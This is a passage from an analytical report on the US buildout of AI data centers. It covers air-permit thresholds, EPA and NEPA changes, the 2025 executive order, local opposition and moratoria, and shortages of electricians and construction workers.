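Other developers design their sites to stay minor sources. An application filed with the Wisconsin DNR, the state's environmental regulator, would add 39 generators of 3 MW each to a data center that already has 39. At the rate in the worked example, all 78 together could emit 774 tons a year. The applicant proposed fitting catalysts to every generator, including the existing ones, and capping the combined site's emissions below 100 tons a year.

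In Texas, a permit for the power company VoltaGrid allows 49.97 tons of nitrogen oxides a year in an area where the threshold is 50 tons. Harder (2026) reports in *Trump moves to ease environmental rules for data centers* that three advocacy groups have threatened to sue over this permit. They allege that companies divide projects or limit them on paper to avoid stricter controls and public review.

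At New Carlisle, a limit just below the threshold reduced potential emissions by 86 percent and put catalysts on every large generator, so such a limit is not in itself evidence of evasion. Dividing a site into separate sources is more open to objection, because each new source can emit up to another 250 tons without the modeling that a major permit requires.

Local opponents have limited influence over a minor permit if the application meets the rules. In April 2026, the Indiana Department of Environmental Management (IDEM) approved 140 more generators for Google's data center in Fort Wayne after hours of public comment. The agency said it had no authority to require solar or wind power instead, according to Indiana Public Media's *IDEM grants Google data center developers permits for additional emergency generators* (2026).

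### Building before a major air permit

A developer who needs a major-source permit also faces federal limits on what it can build before getting the permit. In 1978 EPA allowed developers to clear and grade land, order equipment and store it on site, but not to pour foundations, pave or lay underground pipes. EPA wrote this policy into its regulations in 1980.

Later guidance extended the ban to anything designed to hold the polluting equipment. If a project would not work as intended without that equipment, the whole project had to wait. Under a strict reading, a data center that depends on its own turbines could not start building its shell. In 1993 EPA objected to a retaining wall at a paper company's site, and in 1995 it refused to let builders in cold states pour footings early.

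EPA's main reason for restricting construction before a permit is issued was that a half-finished plant puts pressure on the agency deciding whether to approve it. Officials wrote in 1978 that they did not want a "white elephant." In 1996 EPA warned that letting companies put "equity in the ground" could make it harder for the agency to refuse a permit and for the public to challenge it.

EPA changed its position in September 2025, in a letter about a factory the chipmaker TSMC is building in Arizona. Developers can now put up foundations, structural steel and outer walls while the air permit is pending, according to Jackson Walker's *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource Hub for Data Center Developers*. They still cannot install the polluting equipment, its foundations or its pipes. In May 2026, EPA proposed to add a similar distinction to its regulations. Jackson Walker had expected a final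 rule by September, but EPA still listed the rule as a proposal on October 1.

A developer who puts up the shell during the permit review could save somewhat less than six months, provided that the turbines arrive on time. This rough estimate is based on Abilene, where the first shell was finished about six months after land clearing began. Clearing was already legal before a permit, so the time it took isn't part of the saving. The change would do little for a grid-powered campus that stays a minor source, because the proposal deals mainly with major sources.

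### When federal environmental review applies

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions. It applies to a private project only if the project needs a federal decision, such as an individual wetlands permit, a lease of federal land or a large federal loan. City zoning and state permits are not federal decisions, and Congress has exempted actions under the Clean Air Act. A campus on dry private land can therefore usually avoid NEPA. Some states, including California, New York and Washington, have their own review laws that can apply to projects on private land.

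NEPA can still delay a campus's power supply, as with Project Jupiter's gas pipeline. A power line that crosses federal land may also need federal approval.

Agencies can use a categorical exclusion, which requires little or no study, for routine actions that normally have no significant environmental effect. An environmental assessment determines whether the effects could be significant. If they could, the agency has to write a full environmental impact statement. The White House Council on Environmental Quality counted 1,276 full statements completed from 2010 to 2018. They took 4.5 years on average, with a median of 3.5. These projects include dams, highways and forest plans, so the figures are a poor guide to how long a statement would take for a data center.

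In 2023 Congress set deadlines of two years for an environmental impact statement and one year for an environmental assessment. Agencies can extend these deadlines after consulting the applicant, and an applicant can go to court if an agency misses one. Congress also limited most impact statements to 150 pages, not counting appendices.

The Supreme Court's 2025 decision in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* reduced the risk from lawsuits. The case concerned an 88-mile railway meant to carry oil out of Utah. A lower court had found that the federal railway regulator should have studied the additional drilling and refining that the line would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed this without dissent, holding that judges must defer substantially to an agency's choices about the scope of a study and that the agency did not have to examine the effects of separate projects.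 Agencies must still write these studies, but they can now make them narrower with less risk of losing in court.

### The July 2025 executive order

President Trump's order on data-center permitting covers AI data centers that add more than 100 MW of demand, as well as their power lines, gas pipelines, turbines and other supplies. The text in the Federal Register's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) includes these measures:

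- **NEPA:** Agencies are to identify existing categorical exclusions that could help these projects and create new ones. Federal aid that covers less than half of a project's cost will presumptively not trigger a review.
- **Scheduling:** A federal permitting council can publish a project's review schedule online and move eligible projects into FAST-41, an existing program for coordinating federal permits.
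- **Wetlands:** The Army had 180 days to consider whether data centers need a nationwide permit of their own.
- **Federal land:** The Interior, Energy and Defense departments are to offer suitable sites.

When the Army Corps of Engineers renewed its nationwide permits in 2026, it confirmed that data centers qualify for the existing wetlands permit for commercial projects. It kept the half-acre limit, so a campus that would fill more wetland than that still needs an individual permit.

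In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its own sites for data centers and power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. The sites have large areas of land, some of it close to existing power lines. But leasing federal land is a federal decision, so a campus there can need a NEPA review that it would have avoided on private land. New exclusions from NEPA review would partly offset this.

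An executive order cannot change a statute. *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order to Facilitate Data Center Development*, an analysis by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, notes that many parts of the order require agencies to rewrite regulations, which is slow and likely to bring lawsuits.

### EPA's other changes and the bills in Congress

EPA has also loosened rules for on-site power. Its January 2026 turbine rule reduced requirements for some temporary turbines. Further relief for mobile turbines depends on a definition that EPA had not issued as of May, according to Clark Hill's *EPA’s New Turbine Rules Provide Air Permitting Relief for Data Centers* (2026). Power plants with no connection to the public grid still need air permits, but EPA (2026) said in July that they are outside the Acid Rain Program, which limits sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxide emissions.

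Another proposal would remove the federal minimum requirements for public participation in minor-source permits and let states set their own. This would affect more data centers than the construction rule, since many stay below the major-source threshold. PBS News' *EPA proposal could leave the public in the dark* (2026) reported that the change could make it harder for residents to learabout projects and comment on them. It would save little time where a comment period lasts only 30 days.

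The House passed the SPEED Act, which would narrow NEPA reviews and lawsuits, in December 2025. The Senate passed its own bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (KSFR, *Senate approves controversial bill to speed up permitting reviews*, 2026), on November 19, 2026 (Geman, *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill*, 2026). The bill is meant to speed up reviews of power plants, transmission lines and other energy projects, and to make data centers pay for energy costs (ABC News, *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews*, 2026). It was not yet law when the Senate voted, and if it is enacted, any benefit to a campus on private land would come mainly through its power supply.

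### Supporters, critics and results so far

The pace of the first gigawatt campuses contradicts the administration's general claim that environmental permitting makes it "almost impossible" to build AI infrastructure in the United States. The claim comes from a plan quoted in White & Case's *Trump administration issues executive order to streamline data center development*. The case for specific changes is stronger. In announcing the construction rule, EPA (2026) argues that concrete pads and wiring emit nothing, so making builders wait to install them does not protect anyone's health. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told Harder that faster building and strong environmental safeguards are compatible.

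Michael Gerrard, who founded Columbia University's center for climate law, told Harder that Trump was "attempting a wholesale bypass of environmental law." The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) submitted *Joint Comments of Environmental and Public Health Groups* (2026) on the construction rule. Environmentalists are more divided over the Senate bill. Clean-energy advocates consider it crucial for replacing fossil fuels, while others are skeptical, according to *Long-Awaited Senate Deal to Speed Permitting Faces Familiar Hurdles* (Lavelle and Gearino, 2026).

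EPA's warning from 1996 is still the best argument against early construction. Under its new policy, developers bear the loss if an agency refuses the permit, but an agency will find it harder to refuse once a company has spent billions of dollars on a site. The xAI dispute showed a similar problem, since the company could tell the court that its data centers depended on the challenged turbines.

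No gigawatt campus is known to have opened sooner because of these federal measures. Colossus 2, New Carlisle and Abilene are all on private land, and their developers cleared the land before the July 2025 order. The five later Stargate campuses broke ground after the order, but no developer is known to have said that the order or EPA's new policy saved time. At Project Jupiter, one of the five, federal regulators opened their full review of the pipeline route ten months after the order.

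## How often local opposition stops or delays projects

Most campuses first need a city or county vote. Federal permitting changes do little to affect that vote, and residents have become much better at influencing it. Community opposition ended 16 US data center projects in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier (Johnson, 2026, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*). Other projects were delayed by two months to nearly two years but not cancelled.

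### Who keeps count

Data Center Watch, the most quoted tracker, belongs to the AI security company 10a Labs, which sells the tracker's detailed reports. Heatmap Pro is the paid intelligence service of the climate news site Heatmap. Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct, runs the tracker behind Johnson's figures. All three serve clients who may worry about local opposition, so they have some interest in making it look important. Their counts may still be right, but they depend on the definitions used.

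Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* counts a project as blocked when local authorities refuse it or the developer withdraws it in response to opposition. It counts a project as delayed when opposition has disrupted the original timeline but the developer is still seeking approval. Data Center Watch warns that power supply, incentives and market conditions also contribute, so opposition is rarely the only cause. Heatmap and Relae publish narrower counts, covering only projects that ended.

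| Period | Tracker | Projects | Value | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years to March 2025 | Data Center Watch | 16 | $64 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| Second quarter of 2025 | Data Center Watch | 20 | $98 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| All of 2025 | Data Center Watch | At least 48 | $152 billion to $156 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| All of 2025 | Heatmap | 25 | Not given (4.7 GW) | Canceled |
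| First quarter of 2026 | Data Center Watch | 75 | $130 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| Second quarter of 2026 | Data Center Watch | 45 | $68 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| January to September 2026 | Heatmap | Not given | $260 billion | Canceled |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Heatmap | Not given | $130 billion | Canceled |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Relae | 16 | $64 billion | Canceled |

Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* gives both totals in the 2025 range on the same page. Its *Q1 2026* called the surge of early 2026 "a structural shift rather than a cyclical spike." In the next quarter, the number of affected projects fell by 40 percent and their value by almost half, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). The number was still more than twice that of a year earlier, though the projects' total value was lower than it had been then.

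Cancellations have grown more steadily. Heatmap counted two in 2023 and six in 2024, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026). The 25 projects canceled in 2025 would have used 4.7 GW, more than half of the 8.5 GW that Goldman Sachs says opened in the United States that year. By February 2026, Uptime Institute's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026) had found four more cancellations and another four projects unlikely to proceed.

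Heatmap's dollar total for canceled projects in the third quarter of 2026 is twice Relae's, a gap of $66 billion. Relae appears to be the source of the $64 billion figure in McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026). Epoch estimates that a single gigawatt campus costs $31 billion to $36 billion, so two campuses counted in only one database could explain the gap. Heatmap News considers its figure an undercount because only about 60 percent of projects disclose their planned investment (*Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026*, 2026).

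Some published figures are wrong. Johnson's article puts the value of projects withdrawn or stalled since 2024 at $271 million, which must be an error for $271 billion. The headline of the Tom's Hardware article *More than 75 data center build-outs worth $130 billion* described all the projects Data Center Watch counted for early 2026 as "successfully blocked," although some were only delayed.

### How a single project can dominate a total

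The project list in Data Center Watch's first report shows that a single developer or project accounts for most of each total. Tract, a developer of data center land, accounts for $14 billion of the $17.8 billion in blocked projects, or 79 percent. Prince William Digital Gateway in Virginia accounts for $24.7 billion of the $46.7 billion in delayed projects, or 53 percent. Across the 13 projects with a listed value, the average is about $5 billion and the median is $1.3 billion. The $79 million listed for a project in Santa Clara, California, is what the developer paid for the property, not the cost of the data center. Three more projects have no disclosed value and add nothing to the totals.

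Tract's case also shows that a developer can propose a similar project nearby after one is "blocked". It withdrew its plan for land in Goodyear and Buckeye, Arizona, in May 2024. In August it announced a similar project elsewhere in the Buckeye area, this time with the mayor's support. Data Center Watch treats a new proposal at a nearby location as a distinct project, so it still counted the full $14 billion as blocked. Without it, the blocked total would have been $3.8 billion.

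DC Blox withdrew a proposal near Richmond, Virginia, in November 2024. Three months later it proposed a building a third of the size, on a part of the same property that didn't need rezoning. Data Center Watch's rules classify a revived project as delayed, but it still lists this one as blocked.

The delays vary just as much, even among projects listed in the same column as Digital Gateway. Fort Worth's zoning commission voted against a $750 million campus in July 2024, and the city council approved it two months later. The Santa Clara project lost about five months.

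### Ways to stop or slow a project

Nobody publishes reliable averages for how long each method holds a project, but the documented cases give a rough range.

| Method | How it works | Time held in known cases |
|---|---|---|
| Rezoning or permit vote | Officials refuse a zoning change or special permit | 2 months (Fort Worth) to 22 months (Plaza 500 in Fairfax County, Virginia), or for good |
| Recall or election | Voters replace officials who supported a project | Ended one project in about a month (Cascade Locks, Oregon) |
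| Referendum | Voters decide on zoning or on a project directly | Until the vote, and permanently if opponents win |
| Moratorium | A government stops approving new projects | 6 months to more than 5 years, often 1 year |
| Procedural lawsuit | Opponents argue that officials broke notice or hearing rules | At least 1 year (Warrenton, Virginia) |
| Appeal of an air permit | Opponents ask a board or court to overturn the permit | 5 months in Memphis, without stopping work |
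| Utility case | Residents contest a substation, power line or contract | More than 3 months and unresolved (Plaza 500) |
| Removal of tax breaks | Lawmakers end an exemption the developer counted on | No fixed end |

Opponents often try several ways to stop a project, one after another. Fairfax County deferred the Plaza 500 data center indefinitely in November 2022. The developer refiled in February 2024 and won initial approval that September, but the building also needed a new substation and transmission lines near homes. Residents then took their objections to the state utility commission, which had not decided by March 2025.

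Elections can stop a project after officials have voted for it. In Cascade Locks, voters recalled two port officials in June 2023 for supporting a $100 million data center, and the new board canceled it in July. In Warrenton, every council member who had backed an Amazon data center eventually lost their seat.

Removing tax breaks can stop or delay a project without a zoning vote by raising the developer's costs. Data Center Watch's *Q2 2025 UPDATE* says rollbacks of these breaks contributed to the suspension of major projects in Minnesota and South Dakota. It also reports that 66 percent of the projects facing protests that quarter were blocked or delayed. That rate covers only projects that had already attracted organized opponents, so it overstates the risk to an average project.

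### Five cases

Prince William County approved Digital Gateway, a plan by QTS and Compass for a huge campus beside a Civil War battlefield, in December 2023. Residents filed at least three lawsuits. A judge dismissed one in October 2024, and the plaintiffs appealed. In August 2025 another judge voided the rezoning because the county had not properly advertised the hearing in newspapers, not because of objections about noise and history. The developers appealed, but 20 months after winning the vote they no longer had secure zoning.

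The developer of Project Blue, a data center campus near Tucson, changed its cooling design after the city refused to annex the site. Pima County agreed in June 2025 to sell and rezone 290 acres for the campus of up to 600 MW, which Data Center World's *Washington Greenlights Faster Builds, Raises Oversight Questions* identifies as an Amazon Web Services project. In August, the Tucson council voted unanimously against annexation, which would have given the site city water. The developer, Beale Infrastructure, proceeded under county rules with a design that needed far less water, and state regulators approved the project's power contract in December. The city and county also wrote new ordinances in response to the project, according to the Arizona Corporation Commission (2025).

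Local opposition delayed a Stargate campus in Saline Township, Michigan, by about three months at most. The township board rejected the rezoning in September 2025 by four votes to one. The developer, Related Digital, and the landowners sued within days, arguing that the township was unlawfully excluding a legitimate use of land. The township settled in October and let the project proceed, and Epoch dates the first land clearing to December. A small township facing a well-funded developer has a strong reason to settle, since if it loses in court, it could have to pay legal fees and lose its say over the design.

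Bans are rarer than pauses. Lordstown, Ohio, has banned data centers, but Epoch still lists a small Stargate site there. In September 2026, Woodford County became the first in Kentucky to adopt a permanent ban, according to Strisker's *Data Centers: Weekly Briefing* (2026), a newsletter on local regulation. A ban is probably more effective if it is adopted before any developer applies, because a developer that already has approvals can often claim a right to finish the project.

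Loudoun County, Virginia, is the center of the US data center industry. In November 2026 its supervisors voted to delay approvals of data centers and electrical substations for 12 months, as Cornfield (2026) reports in *Virginia’s Loudoun County Pauses Data Centers Building for 12 Months*. The delay could also affect data centers that already have zoning, since they may still need a substation to get power. Neighboring Prince William County moved in September to end by-right development, which lets developers build without a public vote if the zoning already allows data centers.

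### Moratoria by late 2026

Most states now have at least one city or county that has moved to pause new data centers, according to Aton (2026), in *Coming to a county near you*. Strisker counted eight new moratoria in a single week that September. Their lengths differ widely:

- Harpersville, Alabama, chose six months, and Durham County, North Carolina, nine (Michaels and Chen (2026), in *Durham County approves a nine-month moratorium on large data centers*).
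- Superior, Wisconsin, chose a year, and Santa Fe County, New Mexico, 18 months.
- Independence County, Arkansas, stopped new projects through 2031, citing its limited water supply.

Local governments can also extend pauses. Baltimore County extended its moratorium by a year in September (Bansil, *5 things to know about data centers in Baltimore County*, 2026). Memphis, however, chose a short pause over a one-year moratorium (Building Design+Construction, *Memphis opts for short-term data center pause instead of one-year moratorium*, 2026).

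Many of these places had no local project to stop. Data Center Watch (2026) notes in *Briefing 09/24/2026* that Harpersville and Independence County acted without a local proposal, and that Superior acted after Google proposed a $2 billion data center in a neighboring Minnesota town. Such preemptive moratoria don't appear in counts of blocked projects, but they reduce the number of places where a developer can look for land.

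States have considered far more data center bills than they have enacted. Legislators filed more than 300 in the first six weeks of 2026, and legislators in 14 states proposed a statewide moratorium. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium in April, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. New York later became the first state to impose one when Governor Kathy Hochul announced a year-long pause on new hyperscale data centers.

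Texas took a different approach in August, when Governor Greg Abbott ordered a pause on new grid connections and an audit of projects. This kind of pause doesn't change zoning, and it most affects developers without their own power plants. Aton found other governors and legislatures hesitant to follow New York. Heatmap News' *These 5 States Are Primed for a Data Center Pause* (2026) lists New Hampshire, Arizona, Kansas, Ohio and Oklahoma as the most likely to adopt a pause next.

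A one-year moratorium could add 40 to 50 percent to the schedule of a gigawatt campus that takes 2 to 2.5 years to build, counting from land clearing. The added delay may be smaller if the developer is already waiting several years for a grid connection, because the two waits can overlap. The developer would have to be willing to keep paying for land and equipment in the meantime, without knowing whether the county will approve the project.

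### What polls and elections show

A survey cited in Data Center Watch's first report found that most Americans supported data centers in general but were skeptical of projects in their own community. In late 2025, nearly half of Americans were opposed, according to an Ipsos survey cited by Tom's Hardware. A 2026 TechRadar headline put opposition to AI data centers in people's own communities at 59%.

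The difference of about ten points between those two numbers could come from wording alone, so it is not good evidence of a rise. Answers to a question about "AI data centers" partly reflect people's feelings about AI, while answers to one about "your community" partly reflect concerns about noise and traffic. National samples also provide little information about the views of the few thousand people who live around a proposed campus.

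Online petitions are an even worse guide, because anyone can sign from anywhere. One against a project in Tennessee drew more than 500,000 signatures in the second quarter of 2026, over a third of the total Data Center Watch recorded. The number of opposition groups, another common measure, rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 by March 2026, according to Fortune (2026), but only to 843 by June.

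Opposition comes from both parties. In districts with large projects under consideration, 55 percent of the politicians who had publicly opposed them by early 2025 were Republicans. Republicans tended to object to tax breaks and Democrats to environmental effects, and both worried about the grid. Seventeen ballot measures on data centers advanced during the 2026 election cycle, but Heatmap News' *Was This Really the Data Center Election?* (2026) concludes that the issue probably didn't change many votes in November. Elections in Warrenton and Cascade Locks suggest that it matters much more in small local races, where a few hundred angry voters can replace the people who decide on zoning.

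### The residents' case and the developers' replies

Residents' strongest objection is probably about electricity bills. A large campus may need new power plants and transmission lines, and utilities normally recover the cost of these from all their customers. One resident quoted by Fortune said the cost of upgrades "goes to the people, the consumers of the utility." If the campus closes early or uses less power than forecast, other customers can be left paying for lines built to serve it. Virginia's legislative auditor, JLARC, estimated in 2024 that growing demand from data centers could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill by 2040.

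The other objections are more local. Evaporative cooling uses the most water in hot weather, when supplies are often lowest. Cooling fans make noise day and night. Generators and turbines pollute the air, and neighbors cannot easily check the emissions estimates in the permits. In Manassas, Virginia, Amazon wanted to put 95-foot buildings on farmland and residential land close to homes and schools. The buildings would have stood for decades, but most of the construction jobs would have ended in two or three years. Confidentiality agreements add to the opposition, because officials may know who the tenant is months before residents do.

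Developers answer that few other projects pay as much tax while using so little in local services. A data center adds no children to local schools and, once built, little traffic. JLARC found that data centers provided up to 31 percent of local revenue in Virginia counties where the industry is established. Without that revenue, the counties would have to collect more from homeowners or cut services. On water, developers point to closed-loop cooling, which recirculates liquid instead of evaporating it. JLARC found that most data centers in Virginia used no more water than a large office building, though a few used far more.

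Developers also increasingly offer to pay for their own power, through special rates with minimum payments or on-site generation. A campus with a well-written contract can help other customers by covering part of the grid's fixed costs. Developers still win many votes with these arguments. S&P Global found in January 2026 that many projects were still advancing on promises of jobs and tax revenue.

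Fixing one complaint can worsen another. Cooling without evaporation saves water but usually takes more electricity. A campus with its own gas plant reduces demand on the grid but puts turbines near homes, and Data Center Watch expects such projects to attract additional opposition. The argument that a campus will bring in tax revenue is weak where the county or state has already given most of that revenue away in exemptions, which helps explain why opponents now target the exemptions. The dispute over electricity bills is the easiest to settle by contract, because a campus can be required to pay its share of grid costs even if it leaves, but a contract can do much less about noise or lost farmland.

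### Whether opposition reduces the total or moves it

Cancellations are still a small share of what developers plan. Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Face 'Arc of Outrage,' But Consultant Has a Plan* tracks about $3 trillion of investment in 3,146 US projects due to start construction between 2026 and 2030. At the same rate, the 16 cancellations Relae counted in a quarter would be 64 in a year, or 2 percent of those projects. Heatmap's $260 billion would be nearly 9 percent of the investment. Both percentages are rough because they combine figures from different databases.

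The share is higher in dollars because the canceled projects are large. Those in Relae's data averaged $4 billion, about four times the average planned project. Large campuses may provoke more opposition, or trackers may be more likely to notice when one fails. In either case, a developer planning a gigawatt campus should expect a cancellation risk above 2 percent. Heatmap's data suggest that about half of projects that face sustained opposition are canceled.

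A canceled project can reappear elsewhere. Northeastern University's *Economist Snapshot* quotes Professor Aldrich, who argues that developers facing organized resistance "don't stop building: They relocate." Tract did relocate, and xAI may have done so when it placed turbines across the state line in Mississippi. Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*, reports that construction in the main US markets reached a record in the first half of 2026 and that Atlanta overtook Northern Virginia. That fits with relocation, but available power or cheaper land could also have drawn builders to Georgia.

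How much a blocked project reduces national data center capacity depends on what is scarce. If developers are short of turbines, transformers or chips, a blocked campus frees its equipment for another one, and the country loses little capacity. If they are short of sites with power and willing neighbors, losing a site reduces the total. CBRE, a real-estate company, now lists local approvals beside power and fiber as a constraint. Vacancy in the main markets has fallen to 1.4 percent, so tenants would probably rent more space if developers could supply it. Some cancellations don't reduce capacity because they only remove duplicate applications.

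Even a successful move to a second site delays a project, because the developer has to repeat the land search, the zoning hearings and usually the application for power. BloombergNEF estimates that hyperscalers spend three years on a project before construction, and a late refusal can waste much of that time. Developers also have fewer alternatives as neighboring counties adopt moratoria before anyone applies to build there.

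The record construction of 2026 doesn't show whether local opposition reduces how much gets built, because developers chose those sites before most of the cancellations happened. A campus that lost its zoning vote this year might have opened in 2028 or 2029, so any drop in openings should appear then.

Better data could show sooner whether developers build canceled capacity elsewhere. For each canceled project, a tracker would need to record its capacity, its intended tenant and any parallel applications, then follow the developer to see whether it opened similar capacity elsewhere and how much later. Close votes would be especially useful because counties that narrowly approved a campus should resemble those that narrowly rejected one in most other ways. Comparing what developers later built in and around these counties would separate the effect of opposition from that of cheap land or spare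 power. Utilities' connection queues would also help, since they record when a developer withdraws a request in one place and files one in another.

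## Whether there are enough electricians and construction workers

After winning its zoning vote, a developer has to bring several thousand workers to one site, often in an area with few electricians. So far developers have mostly managed this by paying more than other builders can. Contractors still report a severe national shortage in surveys, yet government statistics show that construction firms hired at the slowest rate on record in February 2026. Both can be right, because a single trade can be scarce near one campus even when construction labor is plentiful overall.

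### What electricians do on a campus

Electrical work is an unusually large part of building a data center because the building's main purpose is to deliver power to chips. Electricity from the substation passes through transformers, switchgear (cabinets of breakers that route power and cut it off in a fault) and backup batteries before it reaches the racks. One AI rack can draw more than twice the maximum power of the 200-amp supply common in new American houses, and Abilene has enough IT power for up to 8,000 such racks. The backup generators need their own connections, as do the pumps and fans that cool the chips.

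Electricians run the conduit, pull and connect the cables, install the switchgear and wire the controls. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), they also read technical diagrams, inspect transformers and circuit breakers, and trace faults with test equipment. Much of this work falls in fit-out and commissioning, when little time remains to recover from a delay.

Most electricians learn through a four- or five-year apprenticeship, with about 2,000 hours of paid work a year plus classes in theory, mathematics and the electrical code. Most states then require a test and a license. Someone who starts in January 2027 will qualify in 2031 or 2032, by which time a developer could have built two gigawatt campuses one after the other. But apprentices work on construction sites from their first year, so they can help build a campus long before they qualify. It's harder to find enough qualified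 electricians to supervise them.

### What the official statistics show

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 821,000 electricians in 2025, two-thirds of them at electrical contractors. It expects 75,900 more by 2035, a rise of 9 percent, compared with 6 percent for construction trades as a whole. It also projects 72,700 openings a year, about 7,600 from growth and the other 65,000 or so from people retiring or changing occupation.

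These figures are hard to reconcile with a popular claim that 10,000 electricians leave the trade each year and only 7,000 join. IBEW Local 3, a branch of the electricians' union, repeated the claim in 2024 alongside a BLS projection of 73,500 openings a year. If only 10,000 of 821,000 electricians left each year, the average career would last 82 years, so the claim can't be true of the whole trade, though it may be true of one part.

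Construction vacancies fell to a low level in late 2025 and have since risen. Employers had 213,000 open jobs at the end of October 2025, one of the lowest levels since before the pandemic, according to ENR, a construction magazine. In February 2026 openings were only 2.4 percent of employment, and Construction Owners reported less hiring and leaving than in any month since the BLS survey began. By the end of October 2026 openings had risen to 259,000, and 3 percent of construction jobs were unfilled (Phillips, 2026, *Construction's labor market turnover sped up in October*). Phillips puts the rise over the year at 32 percent, which implies that BLS has revised the October 2025 figure down to about 196,000.

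Unemployment among construction workers was 3.6 percent in October 2026, compared with 4.1 percent across all industries, according to Contractor's *Construction Employment Dips by 3,000 in October* (2026). Construction is busy in the fall, so the industry's unemployment rate was probably near its low for the year.

None of these employment series separates data centers from other construction. The construction industry employed 8.33 million people in November 2025, according to the trade association Associated General Contractors of America (AGC, 2025). The closest official category to the crews that fit out a data center campus is nonresidential specialty trade contractors, which includes electricians, pipefitters and many others. It had 2.99 million workers in September 2026, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED series *All Employees, Nonresidential Specialty Trade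 Contractors* (2026). Most of them work on offices, factories, hospitals and repairs.

### The estimate of 349,000 missing workers

The most quoted shortage figure comes from Associated Builders and Contractors (ABC), a trade association. ABC estimated that the industry needs 349,000 "net new workers" in 2026 and 456,000 in 2027, according to Construction Executive's *Construction Industry Must Attract 349,000 Workers in 2026 Despite Macroeconomic Headwinds* (2026). The estimate covers all US construction, not just data centers. ABC expected retirements to account for most of the 2026 figure, despite the AI boom.

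ABC's model starts with forecasts of construction spending. ABC assumes that each additional $1 billion, adjusted for inflation, creates demand for about 3,450 jobs, a ratio taken from past data, then accounts for current openings, unemployment and expected retirements. The result depends heavily on the spending forecast. A year earlier, ABC had put the need for 2026 at 499,000 (National Insulation Association, *Construction Industry Must Attract 439,000 Workers in 2025*, 2025). Its estimate was 439,000 for 2025 and more than half a million for each of the two years before that (Construction Dive, *Construction's new worker demand drops to 350,000 in 2026*).

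Construction spending in fact fell 3.2 percent in the year to June 2026, to an annual rate of $2.17 trillion, according to *Power overtakes manufacturing* (2026), by the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. At ABC's ratio, that drop of about $72 billion would reduce the demand for workers by almost 250,000, even before adjusting for higher prices. Yet construction employment was 1.3 percent higher in September than a year before, according to Associated General Contractors of America's *Contractors Add 11,000 Jobs in September, Construction Unemployment Rate Drops to 3.5%* (2026). The historical link between spending and jobs did not hold in 2026, so the model's forecast for any one year deserves little weight.

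ABC's ratio is also too high for data centers. Two years of work by 5,000 people at Abilene comes to 10,000 worker-years. Epoch AI estimates that a campus of this size costs $31 billion to $36 billion, and if chips make up 60 to 70 percent of that, the rest comes to $9 billion to $14 billion. Each $1 billion of the rest pays for roughly 700 to 1,100 worker-years, a fifth to a third of ABC's figure. Much of that money goes to transformers, generators and chillers that factory workers build elsewhere.

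ABC has an interest in a high estimate because its members pay construction wages. It uses the announcement to call for a new visa system for foreign workers and to promote its own training strategy. ABC's chief economist, Anirban Basu, also points out that about a fifth of electricians are over 55. That share does not indicate an unusually old workforce, because 22 percent would be over 55 if electricians worked from age 20 to 65 and were spread evenly by age.

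Other writers have made the estimate sound more certain than it is. IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry, reported it as "almost 350,000 openings in 2026." BLS counts openings directly and found 90,000 fewer than that at the end of October.

### What contractors report

The Associated General Contractors of America's *2026 Workforce Survey Analysis* (2026), conducted with the training organization NCCER, is more useful because it covers particular trades and data centers. Among firms with openings for electricians, 81 percent said they had difficulty filling them. That was the highest share for any trade, but heating and cooling technicians (77 percent) and concrete workers (76 percent) were close behind. The survey also found that more firms had cut their headcount by at least 5 percent (37 percent) than had increased it by that much (34 percent). Since contractors found nearly every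 trade hard to hire even when more firms were shrinking than growing, many of them were probably describing normal conditions.

AGC reports that 88 percent of firms with openings for craft workers (tradespeople paid by the hour) find them "as hard or harder" to fill than a year ago. That figure combines the 50 percent that said harder with the 38 percent that saw no change.

Twenty-eight percent of respondents had worked on a data center in the past year, and the challenge they cited most often was finding workers or subcontractors. Among firms that reported on how data centers affect the labor market, 58 percent said the projects had increased competition for skilled workers, and 49 percent said they had put pressure on wages. Large contractors, the kind that can take on a gigawatt campus, were also growing while the rest of the industry was not. Seventy-nine percent of firms with annual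 revenue above $500 million had increased their headcount by at least 5 percent.

AGC, like ABC, uses its findings to ask for more public money for training and for legal routes for foreign-born workers.

### Reports from building sites

More than 5,000 people were working at Abilene in 2025. IRMI puts the workforce for a typical data center at 1,600 to 1,700 but doesn't say how large such a data center is, so the figure can't be converted into workers per gigawatt. In Kansas City, where Meta and Google are both building, hundreds of members of one laborers' union local went to the two companies' sites each day, according to the public radio station KCUR (2026). The head of the electricians' local there said forecasts of the region's construction over the next decade had risen from $30 billion to $80 billion within two years.

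Richard Osika, a developer of apartments and commercial projects, said crews he was counting on "get booked out or pulled away" when a large data center job is nearby (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Millennials waiting on starter homes got more bad news Friday*). A survey of Georgia construction firms found similar competition for workers who can handle very large projects (Hansen, 2026, *Data center build-out creates new stress test for Georgia construction firms*).

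These accounts describe well how developers recruit, but they can't show how common the problem is because reporters go to the places with the most construction.

### How many workers a gigawatt takes

In *Thoughts on the AI buildout* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the researcher Romeo Dean roughly estimate that a 100 GW buildout would need 417,000 people, scaling up in proportion from Abilene's 5,000 workers for 1.2 GW. They call this estimate naive and expect crews to become more efficient. A more serious problem is that it assumes all 100 GW are under construction at once.

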